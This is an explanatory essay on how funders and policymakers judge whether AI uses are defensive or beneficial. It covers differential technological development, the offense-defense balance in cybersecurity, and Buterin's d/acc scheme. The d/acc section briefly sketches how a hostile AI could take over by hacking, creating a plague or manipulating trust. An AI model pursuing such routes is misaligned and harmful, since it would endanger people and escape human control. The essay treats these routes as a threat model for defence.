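# Criteria for judging whether an AI application is defensive or beneficial

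## What does it mean to call a use of AI defensive or beneficial?

A use of artificial intelligence (AI) is defensive if its net effect is to make an attack or accident less likely or less damaging. It is beneficial if it leaves people better off overall, whether or not it protects them from a threat. Funders, AI developers and governments increasingly say they want to speed up such uses and hold back harmful ones, so a project's label can affect whether it gets money and access to powerful systems. The thinking behind these labels is older than the current generation of AI. Much of it grew out of worries about nanotechnology, nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, and many of the standard examples still involve those technologies.

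### The basic terms

Technology is dual-use if people can use it for both protective or peaceful purposes and harmful ones. A hammer can drive nails or crush skulls, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted in *Existential Risks* (2002). Almost everything is dual-use by this definition, so the term alone is a poor way to classify technologies. *Biosecurity, Biosafety, and Dual Use*, a book chapter on biotechnology, instead describes a spectrum of risk on which a technology's place shifts as rules change and as people combine it with other inventions. Metallurgy became a foundation for nuclear weapons, though the scientists who worked on it probably never suspected it would.

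The offense-defense balance in a given domain is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with how easy it is to protect against attack. In bicycle theft, for example, thieves have the advantage if they can cut the usual lock in seconds with a cheap tool. A lock that takes ten noisy minutes to cut with a power saw shifts the advantage toward owners, but it doesn't change the balance in burglary. The balance is harder to measure than to define.

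A seat belt is an everyday defensive use of technology. The word "net" matters in the definition because protecting one person can shift the same harm onto someone else. *Thinking Out Loud*, a forum post on safety technologies, gives two examples: SUVs shift risk onto smaller cars, and flood barriers increase erosion on neighboring properties. A dishwasher is beneficial but not defensive, since it saves its owner time rather than protecting against harm.

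The last term is counterfactual effect, the difference an application, grant or access decision makes compared with what would have happened without it. If someone buys a neighbor a smoke alarm a week before the landlord was going to install one, the gift adds only a week of protection, however good the alarm is. A funder who looks only at the alarm's quality will overestimate the gift's effect.

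Defensive and beneficial overlap, but each can occur without the other:

| | Beneficial overall | Not beneficial overall |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive | A vaccine-design tool | A missile interceptor that emboldens its owner |
| Not defensive | An AI tutor | A scam generator |

A missile shield can protect its owner from attack and still make the world more dangerous. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) discusses the "Star Wars" program, Ronald Reagan's proposed shield to defend the United States against long-range missiles. Many analysts argued that this seemingly defensive system would upset mutually assured destruction, in which neither side dares to strike because the other could still strike back. A country with less to fear from retaliation is readier to strike first. The shield might not even protect its owner if it provokes a frightened rival into acting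 rashly, a possibility Nielsen also raises.

The vaccine tool's place in the top left cell is also less certain than it looks. *Panoptic dual-use management* (Sandbrink, 2023), a doctoral thesis on preventing deliberate pandemics, includes viral engineering for vaccine design as one of several case studies of research that could help somebody build a pathogen. The tool belongs in the top left only if its protective effect outweighs that risk.

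### What the label attaches to

The table labels applications, but one could also label a general model, a single capability of that model, or a deployment, meaning an application as used by particular people.

A tutor and a scam generator can both run on the same large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The model is dual-use, and so is its capability for fluent, patient conversation tailored to one reader, which is as useful for defrauding someone as for teaching a struggling pupil. Anders Sandberg, in the book chapter *Differential Technology Development*, thought it very foreseeable that scaling up language models would enable new forms of scams. The labels differ only at the level of the application: the tutor is beneficial, the scam generator is harmful, and a filter that warns bank customers about fraudulent messages is defensive. An application's label can also depend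 on who uses it. A program that writes convincing fake bank emails is defensive when a bank's security staff use it to teach employees what fraud looks like, but it is a scam generator if the vendor sells it to anyone with a credit card.

*Achieving bottom-up ethical, legal, and societal implications and responsible research and innovation* points out that protein models such as AlphaFold 3 can likewise help biologists pursue safer designs and also amplify risks. Even for a finished vaccine, deployment can affect whether it counts as defensive. Nielsen observes that denying some group access to a vaccine can turn it into something close to a weapon.

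Nobody can really check the claim that a model is defensive until someone specifies what the model is for and who will have it. Labels become more reliable as they move from describing the model to describing a deployment, but they also require more knowledge of the users. Models still need to be judged, because a developer who releases a general model without restrictions also makes possible every application that other people can build on it.

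### Differential technological development

The policy idea behind the labels is differential technological development, which means speeding up risk-reducing technologies relative to risk-increasing ones. Bostrom named it in 2002, and his argument started from doubt that bans would work. If a technology has large commercial potential, the world probably cannot stop it, because there are too many independent powers and too little surveillance to enforce a ban everywhere. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on nanobots that copy themselves in the wild could end humanity. People can still influence how fast various technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order.

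In biotechnology this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. Bostrom called developments that help offense and defense equally "neutral" from a security perspective, unless they are made by countries "we identify as responsible" and add to a lead over potential enemies. Because of this exception, whether a development counts as neutral depends on who decides which countries are responsible.

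Bostrom's definition also combined "defensive" and "beneficial." He called for faster progress on beneficial technologies, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies." By that wording, an AI tutor qualifies, but a vaccine has higher priority. Nielsen notes that people often shorten the idea to a preference for defensive over offensive work. The shorter version leaves out the tutor, which is beneficial but not defensive.

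Some of the original labels now look doubtful. The 2002 paper listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth promoting because it would help with other dangers such as nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as differential technological development, although he thinks it at least plausible that such work will prove essential. The paper also listed surveillance, which Bostrom expected to reduce risk and Nielsen expects to increase it by default. People changed their minds over those two decades about which danger was most pressing, while the definition stayed the same, and Nielsen wonders how far the labels follow whatever the public is worrying about.

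Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* applied the idea to the timing of advanced AI. *Differential technology development*, a 2022 preprint by Sandbrink, Hobbs, Swett, Dafoe and Sandberg, gave it a fuller academic treatment. The group, mostly at the University of Oxford, moved the discussion from single inventions to portfolios of technologies. Governments already promoted low-emission energy to limit the damage from fossil fuels, and the group argued that funders and regulators could use similar interactions between technologies to reduce other risks. By the end of 2023, the abstract made more modest claims, presenting the approach as one way to generate policy options and not as a substitute for broader governance. A journal published the paper in 2024 as *Risk-sensitive innovation*.

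The group's most useful contribution here is a typology of the ways one technology can lower the risk from another. Their summary of the preprint distinguishes these ways after defining a risk-increasing technology as one that causes insidious harm or could cause a catastrophe.

- Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself. Sandberg's examples include carbon capture at fossil-fuel power plants and the coded locks that the United States began to put on nuclear weapons in the 1960s. Methods for making an AI system well-behaved belong here.
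- Defensive technologies lower the risk and leave the risky technology as it is. New encryption that can withstand quantum computers is a good case, since it does nothing to the quantum computers. Sandberg also lists seat belts, which shows how soft the line is: a seat belt leaves the engine alone, but it comes bolted into the car.
- Substitute technologies deliver similar benefits at less risk, as clean energy does in place of coal and oil.

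Safety technologies, defensive technologies and substitutes can all count as defensive uses in the broad sense, even though only one is called defensive. The distinction still matters in practice because each type needs different people to cooperate. A safety technology has to be adopted by the makers or owners of the risky thing, who may delay. The American military resented the coded locks on nuclear weapons, and installation lagged for years. A defensive technology can usually go ahead without the consent of those makers or owners, while a substitute has to attract customers.

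### When the order can change

According to Sandbrink and colleagues, classifying a technology as defensive or beneficial can guide action only if people can anticipate or identify what the technology will do and can change when it arrives. They consider both "sometimes viable", which is probably right.

People have a mixed record of predicting how technologies will be used and what effects they will have. Sandberg recalls that Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, claimed it would make war impossible. He also recalls that Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish a book on surfaces that do not reflect radar, which American engineers translated and used for the stealth bomber. Prediction is easier when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology. With nuclear weapons, for example, people could foresee the danger from the energy of the reaction long before anyone built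 a bomb. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly enough for people to observe its effects. General-purpose technologies such as AI have unpredictable effects, both good and bad, which is another reason to prefer labelling applications over labelling models.

Delaying a technology is harder than speeding one up. In Sandberg's survey, bans tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one body makes the decision. They tend to fail when people badly want the technology and can develop it cheaply out of sight. American export controls on encryption ran into this problem in the 1990s because code is easy to carry across a border. Advanced AI falls in between, because training a leading model takes enormous data centers but copying the finished model takes only some storage.

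Acceleration looks more promising than restraint. The price of solar modules has dropped by about 20% with every doubling of the total volume shipped, so ten doublings bring it to 0.8¹⁰, or roughly 11% of where it started. Early support for solar worked very well, even though the technology was not yet competitive. Acceleration also needs less agreement than restraint does. If twenty laboratories each consider releasing something harmful, and each has an independent 5% chance of misjudging it as safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This is the unilateralist's curse. Sandberg points out that it also has an upside, because a protective project can go ahead even if only one funder sees its value, though the same is true of a harmful project labelled as protective.

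If people will sooner or later invent everything important, as Bostrom has conjectured, a grant will rarely determine whether something is invented. It can still bring the invention forward by years, which may matter a great deal. Sandberg imagines a world in which vaccines came before long-range sea voyages, and reckons that it would have escaped the massive pandemics in the New World. According to the original abstract of the 2022 preprint, the approach could be useful even late in the spread of a harmful technology, but later abstracts omit this claim.

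Two recent papers identify limits to favoring defensive technology. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on it in a world that regulates AI only lightly, because the defenses would have to be good enough in every relevant domain, including against every kind of weapon of mass destruction. This seems a strong objection to defense as a complete strategy but a much weaker one to defense as a way of choosing between projects, and the paper itself allows that the approach might avoid some risks. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) considers how fast a single technology scales up, rather than the order in which technologies are invented. Its model lets a harmful technology become a good one at a rate λ(*l*, *t*), where *l* is the scale of use and *t* is time, and assumes that λ never rises as *l* grows, since harms are harder to fix once a technology is everywhere.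 Scaling up slowly then gives people time to learn about the technology and build protective measures, and on this view even a use correctly labeled defensive or beneficial can spread too fast.

### Four tests and two decisions

"Speed up the risk-reducing ones" is still too vague for someone with a particular AI project on the desk. Four more specific tests are in use:

- Does the use help defenders more than attackers?
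- Does it spread protection and power widely, or concentrate them in a few hands? This concern is central to d/acc, Vitalik Buterin's program of decentralized, democratic, differential and defensive acceleration of technology.
- Does it make society more resilient to shocks?
- Does the project also advance dangerous capabilities as a side effect?

The tests should help with decisions about funding and access. In funding decisions, the judge usually has a proposal for an application that does not exist yet and has to guess at its counterfactual effect. A label can help with that without being very precise. Sandbrink's thesis, for instance, suggests using dual-use risk only as a tiebreaker between projects on the brink of getting funded. In access decisions, the model already exists, and a developer or government must decide who may use which of its capabilities, and how soon.

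## How can one tell whether a use helps defenders more than attackers?

Scholars of international relations debated for decades whether railways, tanks and missiles favored attackers or defenders. People who judge AI applications have borrowed that debate's central concept, the offense-defense balance, which is hard to measure in both fields. Software security is the best place to try applying it, because both sides already use AI there and several firms record how soon attacks start and how soon fixes are installed.

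### Jervis's two questions

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis tried to explain why countries that only want to be left alone still get into arms races. When one country arms for safety, it alarms its neighbors, who arm in turn, and this can leave everyone less safe. Jervis argued that the severity of this "security dilemma" depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage, and on whether an observer can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one.

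When defense has the advantage, a country can answer its neighbor's buildup with a smaller one, and the arms race subsides. When offensive and defensive postures look different, a peaceful country can protect itself without frightening others, and an aggressor's weapons purchases give warning. The worst case is when attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell the two postures apart. Jervis thought Europe before 1914 came close to this, partly because its leaders misjudged the technology. They expected attackers to win a short war, but trenches and machine guns gave the defense an overwhelming advantage.

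If defensive AI tools are easy to tell from offensive ones, a funder can fund only the defensive ones. If they aren't, the money will help both sides, and a project is defensive only if defenders gain more from it than attackers do.

Jervis conceded that many weapons are hard to classify as offensive or defensive. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles covering the battlefield, even though such missiles seem purely defensive because they have to wait for the other side's planes. Jervis still thought comparisons were possible, and two of the 1978 tests carry over fairly well to software. Under the first, a weapon is defensive if it can keep an enemy out but cannot enter the enemy's territory, like a fortress. A program that installs fixes on its owner's computers passes this test because it is useless against anybody else's. Under the second, a weapon is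 defensive if a side would not need it when its rival had none. France in 1940 would not have needed tanks if Germany had had none, but Germany needed tanks to break through the French lines in any case. A tool that turns known flaws into working break-ins looks offensive by this standard, since defenders mostly want it to see what attackers could do. A tool that finds flaws is much harder to classify, because attackers and defenders both need to find them.

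### Four measures of advantage

Jack Levy, another political scientist, objected in 1984 that scholars were using one name for several quantities. Some meant how easily an army could conquer territory, others the resources an attacker needed to overcome a defender, and others the incentive to strike first. A hypothesis about war can be plausible under one definition and implausible under another, so Levy doubted that the concept, as it stood, was much use to theorists.

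Glaser and Kaufmann answered this sort of criticism in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* by defining the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If it takes $3 million of forces to beat $1 million of defenses, the ratio is 3 to 1 and defense has the advantage. This measure is convenient for a funder if somebody knows the costs, but in cybersecurity nobody really does. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, mentions cost estimates for offensive operations that differ by a factor of a million.

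Another option is to hold both sides' resources fixed and estimate how likely an attack is to succeed. Probability of success suits cyberattacks, whose outcomes are uncertain, but it counts a defaced website and a paralyzed hospital as one success each. Expected damage accounts for the difference by multiplying each attack's probability by the loss it would cause. Of these measures, it is closest to the definition of a defensive use, which includes making attacks less damaging as well as less likely. It is also the hardest to estimate, because rare, very large losses can make up most of the total.

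A different kind of measure is the incentive to strike first, which depends on whether an actor does better by attacking now than by waiting. Most writers after Jervis have left it out of the offense-defense balance, but it still matters for AI. An attacker who expects defenders to discover a flaw soon has a reason to use it today, so Lohn thinks faster discovery by defenders could make attackers more aggressive, although plentiful new flaws would weaken that incentive.

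A project can improve one of these measures while worsening another. Suppose a hundred clinics keep patient records on their own servers, and an attack on any one of them has a 10% chance of success. They then move the records to one shared system guarded by AI, where an attack has a 1% chance. An attack is now a tenth as likely to succeed, but a successful one exposes a hundred clinics' records instead of one clinic's, so the expected loss per attack rises from 0.1 clinics to 1. The move reduces total expected damage only if attackers make fewer than a tenth as many attempts as before.

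The likelihood of war alone doesn't show how well states fare under a given balance of offense and defense. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. Both do best when defense has a strong advantage, since they can keep the peace with little spending on arms. A strong offensive advantage makes war likely, but the wars tend to be smaller, quicker and less costly. The states do worst in between, where they have to pay for large arsenals to deter attack and any war that breaks out is large.

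### When both sides get better

A use that favors defenders today may not do so next year, because a widely available AI tool makes both attackers and defenders more capable. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examine what happens as both sides invest more. They define F(*A*, *D*) as the success an attacker can expect from investing *A* against a defender who invests *D*, then increase both investments while keeping their ratio fixed. In their models of ground invasions and software flaws, this growth benefits attackers at first and defenders later.

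Defense can become much more effective once the investment is large enough to close all the gaps attackers would otherwise find. For example, if a country can afford to wall off only half its border, an invader goes around, so a wall along the whole border is worth far more than twice as much as a wall along half of it. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940.

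In software the gaps are zero-days, flaws that an attacker has discovered and the people responsible for the software have not. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume a fixed number of flaws, *N*, and define a unit of effort as enough to find one flaw on average. As long as neither side's effort exceeds *N*, the attacker can expect to hold this many zero-days:

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

With 10 flaws and one unit of effort from each side, the expected number of zero-days is 0.9. It rises to 2.5 when both sides put in 5 units, falls back to 0.9 at 9 units, and reaches zero at 10. The attacker's effort relative to the defender's also changes: to expect one zero-day, an attacker needs only 2 units against a defender who puts in 5, but 10 units against a defender who puts in 9. A single ratio of attacker to defender effort for "cyber" would therefore be misleading even if somebody could measure it.

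Defenders can expect to gain in the end if they nearly always win wherever they have full coverage, and if they can afford and physically manage to cover everything. If either condition fails, they may still gain, but the argument doesn't guarantee it. Missile defense probably fails the first condition. If a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting, 4% of the missiles get through. That is 4 out of 100 or 40 out of 1,000, so growth on both sides keeps helping the attacker. Enough interceptors to form a solid wall would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider the case of drone swarms uncertain, and they left phishing and pathogens for later work. A claim that a fraud filter or a biosecurity tool will follow the software pattern therefore needs a supporting reason, such as a way for defenders to cover every gullible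 customer or every possible germ.

### An illustration with ten flaws

The following model is an illustration, not an estimate for any real product. A piece of software has *N* flaws. The defender finds each one with probability *p* and fixes it, and the attacker finds each one with probability *q*, independently of the defender. An attacker holds a particular unfixed flaw if the attacker found it and the defender missed it, which has probability *q*(1 − *p*). The chance that this happens for none of the *N* flaws is (1 − *q*(1 − *p*))ᴺ, so the chance that the attacker holds at least one unfixed flaw is:

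1 − (1 − *q*(1 − *p*))ᴺ

The table gives this chance for 10 flaws when both sides are equally good at finding them. The last column assumes that users install only half of the defender's fixes, so *p* becomes *p*/2.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | All fixes installed | Half of fixes installed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 99.1% |
| 0.9 | 61% | 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 9.5% | 99.9% |

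A flaw-finding tool that anyone can buy may favor attackers or defenders, depending on how good both sides already are at finding flaws. If the tool raises each side's chance of finding a given flaw from 0.1 to 0.5, the danger rises from 61% to 94%, so its net effect is offensive. If a later version that does the same job raises each side's chance from 0.5 to 0.9, the danger falls back to 61%, so that version is defensive.

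Rules about who may use a cyber model can matter more than its quality. If defenders alone move from 0.5 to 0.9, the danger falls from 94% to about 40%, but if attackers alone do, it rises to 99.7%.

The right-hand column is more worrying. Patch lag is the time between finding a software flaw and installing the fix where it matters, and the model represents it crudely as the share of fixes that users have not yet installed. When half the fixes are missing, the danger never falls, however good the tools get. If the two sides are equally matched, the later phase that favors defenders occurs only if users install more than half of the fixes. Even if users install 90% of fixes and each side finds 99% of flaws, the attacker has a 68% chance of holding at least one flaw that still works. Judging whether a tool is defensive therefore requires knowing how many fixes users install, as well as how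 well the tool finds flaws.

When users are slow to install patches, a defender's discovery can even help the attacker, because a published fix shows a skilled reader where the flaw was. The formula misses this effect because it treats the two searches as independent. Suppose there are 10 flaws, attackers have a 10% chance of finding each one by themselves, and defenders are not looking. Attackers then have a 65% chance of finding at least one. Now suppose defenders find half of the flaws and publish fixes, users install half of those fixes, and attackers work out every published flaw. Each flaw now has a 25% chance of having a published fix that users have not installed, plus a 5% chance of being missed by defenders and found by attackers unaided. The attackers' chance of holding at least one usable flaw rises to 97%. The assumption that attackers read every patch is extreme, but the direction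 of the effect is right.

Some other simplifications make the model too pessimistic. Lohn notes that an intruder may also have to get past firewalls, antivirus software and systems that look for odd behavior, so one unfixed flaw is seldom enough for a successful attack. Attackers and defenders with similar AI tools will probably find many of the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap helps defenders. But the model is too optimistic in assuming ten flaws, which is very few for a large program. With 100 flaws, the 9.5% in the table becomes 63%. The model also holds the number of flaws fixed, although developers keep adding code, increasingly with AI, and it treats all flaws as equally dangerous when some are worse than others.

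### How AI could shift the cyber balance

A broader analysis has to consider much more than finding flaws. Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, collected nine arguments from the literature that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do. Lohn added 48 claims that other scholars had made about the character of cyber conflict, asked how AI might strengthen or weaken each argument and claim, and identified 44 possible effects.

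Several of these effects favor defenders, especially small ones. Large companies employ skilled security teams, whereas a water utility or a school may have nobody with time to work through a security standard of nearly 500 pages. An AI with security expertise could configure the school's network, watch its alerts all night and clean up old code that human programmers find boring. Small organizations might even become harder targets than large ones, because they have less to protect. Defenders also control their own machines, so they can run a large model on them, while an intruder inside the network must use a small model or send data out and risk detection.

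AI could help attackers mainly by letting them make more attempts and by giving expertise to people who lack it. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts will succeed. If attackers make a thousand attempts instead, defenders have to cut the chance per attempt to 0.1% to keep the overall risk about the same, although the extra attempts also give defenders more chances to notice the attacker and trace the attack. Meanwhile, organizations are making themselves more vulnerable by adding AI components that outsiders can deceive and by removing the manual controls they would need after an attack.

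Lohn concludes that there is no single answer to whether AI will favor offense or defense, which is reasonable for a domain that includes ransomware gangs, spies, hospitals and nuclear laboratories. Lohn cares less about which side is ahead than about which way AI will shift the balance. That is the right question for judging applications, because a tool that narrows the gap can be defensive even where attackers remain far ahead.

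For a funder, the most useful point is that patches take much longer to install than to write, because an update can interrupt a service, require a restart or break something else. Writing them has not historically been the main problem, so Lohn sees more opportunity in AI that tests updates than in AI that writes them faster. In the ten-flaw model, better testing raises the share of fixes installed, and the other improvements do little good without that.

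### Measurements from 2026

*Google Threat Intelligence Group's Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era (2026)* found that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws, and which kinds they discover. Kovacs reports in the SecurityWeek article *Google* (2026) that flaws found with AI are more likely to allow remote code execution. Such flaws are among the most serious, because they let an attacker run programs on a victim's computer from somewhere else. Defenders gain a lot by finding them first if they can install the fixes, but otherwise the discovery is very dangerous.

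*Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported in July that attackers had exploited just 1% of the flaws discovered with AI. A researcher at VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, said that AI was for now helping research on flaws more than exploitation. This is encouraging but not very strong evidence that AI helps defenders more. Attackers exploit only a small share of all published flaws, so the 1% means little without the same figure for flaws found without AI. Attackers who find a flaw with AI are also unlikely to announce how they did it, so their discoveries may be missing from the count.

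The figures on timing are worse. "Time to exploit" measures the gap between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the flaw. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* also gives the 2025 figure. A negative number means that attacks begin, on average, before a patch exists. The average covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and a few that they used secretly for months can lower it substantially. It also began falling well before today's AI models, so AI cannot be the whole explanation.

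Attacks that follow disclosure also come quickly. In the security company Rapid7's data for the third quarter of 2026, 71% of exploitation began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Patching takes far longer. Moody's found that flaws known to be exploited took a median of 87 days to patch (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). The two companies measured different things, so the difference between their figures doesn't show how long users are in danger. But since half of the cases Moody's measured took more than 87 days, the ten-flaw model's assumption that users have installed half of the fixes, which left the defender with poor prospects, is optimistic for the first week.

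*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes a single operator who, on August 31, directed a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management server that schools and offices use. The agents wrote exploits for two flaws disclosed four days earlier and broke into a first victim in under four hours. The security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 compromised organizations in 48 countries, about half of them schools. The operator used a cheap open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The account comes from a newsletter by the venture-capital firm a16z, and one dramatic case is weak evidence about the average attack. Still, it matters for access decisions, because restrictions on the most advanced models would not have stopped this operator.

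These measurements suggest that defenders' priorities should depend on when attacks begin. If attackers exploit a flaw before a patch is available, installing patches faster can't prevent the first attacks, so defenders need to find the flaw earlier or limit the damage. If attacks begin within days of disclosure, another tool for finding flaws may add little, or even do harm by publishing more flaws than a school's only technician can fix. An AI tool that safely cut the 87 days to 5 would have a much stronger claim to be defensive.

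## How does d/acc classify technologies?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed d/acc in November 2023, a month after the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto for faster technological progress through markets. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) agreed that technology had made life far better and that delaying it did great harm. But he also thought its direction mattered, and he did not expect the pursuit of profit to lead automatically to the right one. His scheme for sorting technologies starts with defense.

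### What counts as an attack

Buterin uses "attack" much more broadly than Jervis and his successors, who had armies in mind. He means doing things that go against other people's interests and that they feel the need to react to. Hacking and invasion are attacks in this sense, as are spam, scams and false rumors. In practice he also includes natural threats, such as a virus that nobody released.

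Read literally, the definition is too broad, because it would count ordinary competition as an attack and a tool for keeping rivals out of a market as a defense. A shop that undercuts its neighbor acts against the neighbor's interests, and the neighbor will feel the need to react. An AI tutor does the same to human tutors.

Buterin doesn't draw that conclusion, and he offers a partial safeguard. People can feel real pain at speech that offends them or a way of life that disgusts them, but he thinks a free society usually does better to tolerate such things than to argue over which kinds of disgust deserve action. He reserves defensive technology for cases where tolerating the harm is unrealistic. This rules out some silly cases, but someone still has to judge which harms are tolerable.

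Besides safety, Buterin favors defense because people turn to coercion when they can't easily protect themselves. Faster vaccines leave less reason to pursue people who spread a disease, and secure computers leave less reason to invade everyone's privacy to find hackers. He thinks Switzerland's mountains helped it survive while its provinces held much of the power. A funder could apply this idea by asking what people would do to protect themselves without the proposed tool. If the likely alternative is a quarantine or a surveillance program, the tool is worth more than its direct protection suggests.

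### Four domains

Buterin divides defensive technology into the world of atoms and the world of bits. He divides the world of atoms by size, into large-scale physical defense and biological defense. The world of bits contains cyber defense, where people can in principle easily agree who the attacker is, and information defense, where agreement is hard.

Buterin considers resilient infrastructure a more underrated form of large-scale physical defense than missile interceptors, which get most of the attention. He expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains rather than from the blast and radiation. His examples include Starlink, the satellite internet service that helped keep Ukraine connected after the Russian invasion, and tools that let people live comfortably without long international supply chains. He sees little risk that such tools will help an attacker. They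 also mostly avoid the problem with Reagan's missile shield, which was that a protected country may be more willing to attack. Being able to make its own spare parts gives a town little extra reason to attack anyone, though a whole country that expected to live comfortably through a nuclear war might be more willing to risk one.

Biological defense includes air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light, cheap tests, masks, vaccines and the monitoring of wastewater for new diseases. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) imagines an outbreak in 2042 that dies out because buildings already filter their air and about 60% of people follow simple advice about masks and staying home. The arithmetic is plausible. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect three others, filters halve that, and the 60% who follow the advice each cut their spread by 60%. Each case then leads to 3 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6)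 = 0.96 new ones, so the outbreak shrinks. Without the filters, each case leads to 1.92 new ones, and the outbreak grows. Air filters are also among the most purely defensive technologies, because they can't be used to infect people. Vaccines are less clear-cut, because some rely on viral engineering.

In cyber defense, people usually agree on who is at fault, as when a hacker empties a stranger's digital wallet or floods a website with traffic to knock it offline. Buterin's examples of defensive technologies here include secure chips in phones, browsers that keep web applications away from a user's files, and zero-knowledge proofs, which cryptographically prove a fact without revealing anything else. A person could use one to prove they are a citizen of a country without revealing which citizen they are.

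However, everyone can agree that ransomware gangs are attackers and still disagree about whether a program that finds software flaws is defensive. Buterin's division of the digital world shows where people will argue about the threat, but a funder still has to work out whom the tool helps.

### Why information defense is the hardest to judge

Information defense has both problems. Buterin's examples of information defense include prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts, and Community Notes, which lets users of X (formerly Twitter) attach corrections to misleading posts. Scam warnings in cryptocurrency wallets fall between cyber and information defense because whether something is a scam is less subjective than most political controversies but more subjective than whether somebody broke into a computer.

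Anyone classifying a misinformation filter as defensive first has to know which claims are false. A filter that blocks a true claim harms the speaker and everyone who needed to hear it, which makes it an attack in Buterin's sense. This can happen even when respectable experts decide what is true. Buterin complains that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. A filter that relied on its guidance would have removed correct warnings during the pandemic.

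Community Notes tries to avoid the problem by favoring notes that people across the political spectrum approve of. Suppose 80% of raters lean left. One note appeals to 90% of them and 10% of right-leaning raters, while another appeals to 60% of each group. The partisan note would win a simple vote by 74% to 60%, but the other would win under a rule that requires support from both sides. This makes it harder for one faction to use the system against its opponents. The rule doesn't guarantee truth, because both sides can be wrong, and it may leave a false claim uncorrected when one side is determined to believe it.

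Buterin admitted in 2023 that calling some of these tools "defense" was a bit of a stretch. His example was Polis, a program that helps a divided community find points of agreement. Polis mainly helps well-meaning people reach a decision, whether or not anyone is attacking them.

### Survive and thrive

The 2025 essay accommodated such tools by adding an axis from "survive" to "thrive." Community Notes, which Buterin describes as suited to highly adversarial settings, belongs toward the survive end, and Polis, which suits more cooperative settings, belongs toward the thrive end. Survive roughly matches defensive use, and thrive matches uses that are beneficial but not defensive.

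Buterin's main point about the axis is that the same knowledge often serves both ends:

| Technology | Helping people survive | Helping people thrive |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power and batteries | Electricity that doesn't depend on a central supplier | Clean economic growth |
| Computing on private data without exposing it | Better privacy | More data for science |
| Research on viruses that linger in the body | Treatment for Long Covid | Possibly slower aging |

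The link to aging is speculative. It depends on early evidence that lingering viruses may contribute to Alzheimer's disease.

The axis makes the scheme more honest, since a useful tool can now qualify without an invented attacker to defend against. But it also makes membership less informative. A project that fit d/acc in the 2023 version was supposed to protect somebody from something, while in the 2025 version it may only make life better, which most grant applicants believe their projects do. A funder whose money is meant for defense therefore has to ask which end of the axis a project serves, and by how much. For example, a battery company that mentions blackouts in its application but sells almost entirely to owners of electric cars belongs at the thrive end.

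### AI as a tool and as an agent

AI has no domain of its own in this scheme. People can use it in all four domains, and it can also be the attacker. If an AI took over the world, Buterin expects it would do so by hacking computers, creating a plague or persuading people to trust it or distrust one another. Cyber, biological and information defense each protect against one of these routes. A good air filter, for example, helps protect people from airborne viruses, including any that a hostile AI creates.

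For AI itself, Buterin distinguishes tools that people direct from highly autonomous agents. He wants developers to build "mecha suits for the human mind," named after the giant robots that a pilot controls from inside, and to avoid creating self-sustaining intelligent life. A tool that keeps responding to its user should cause a catastrophe only if the user wants one. In a 2024 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Buterin described making a picture with AI over about twenty rounds of correction, which is much closer to his ideal than typing one request and accepting the result. His longer-term path involves devices that connect brains to computers and, eventually, people merging with AI. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, May 2026) discusses a related idea, "sanctuary technology," which provides safety and coordination without taking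 away people's freedom or agency.

This distinction is about losing control of AI, which is a different danger from misuse. The agents that attacked the print-management servers in August were doing what their operator wanted, so that attack was misuse. A program that tests and installs security updates all night without supervision is fairly autonomous, yet it may be one of the most defensive uses of AI. Human direction is a reason to worry less about losing control of an AI, but a funder still has to ask what the human is using it to do.

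The tool category may also be unstable. In the 2024 interview, Rob Wiblin compared a human-AI combination to an airplane built around a bird, which would fly worse than an ordinary airplane, and argued that competition would push people to drop the human part. Buterin replied that intelligence is harder to specify than flight and that developers already build AI out of human writing, so the human part may continue to contribute something. He conceded that competition might eventually prove too strong, and he had made much the same point against human control of superintelligence in his 2023 essay.

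### Blurred edges

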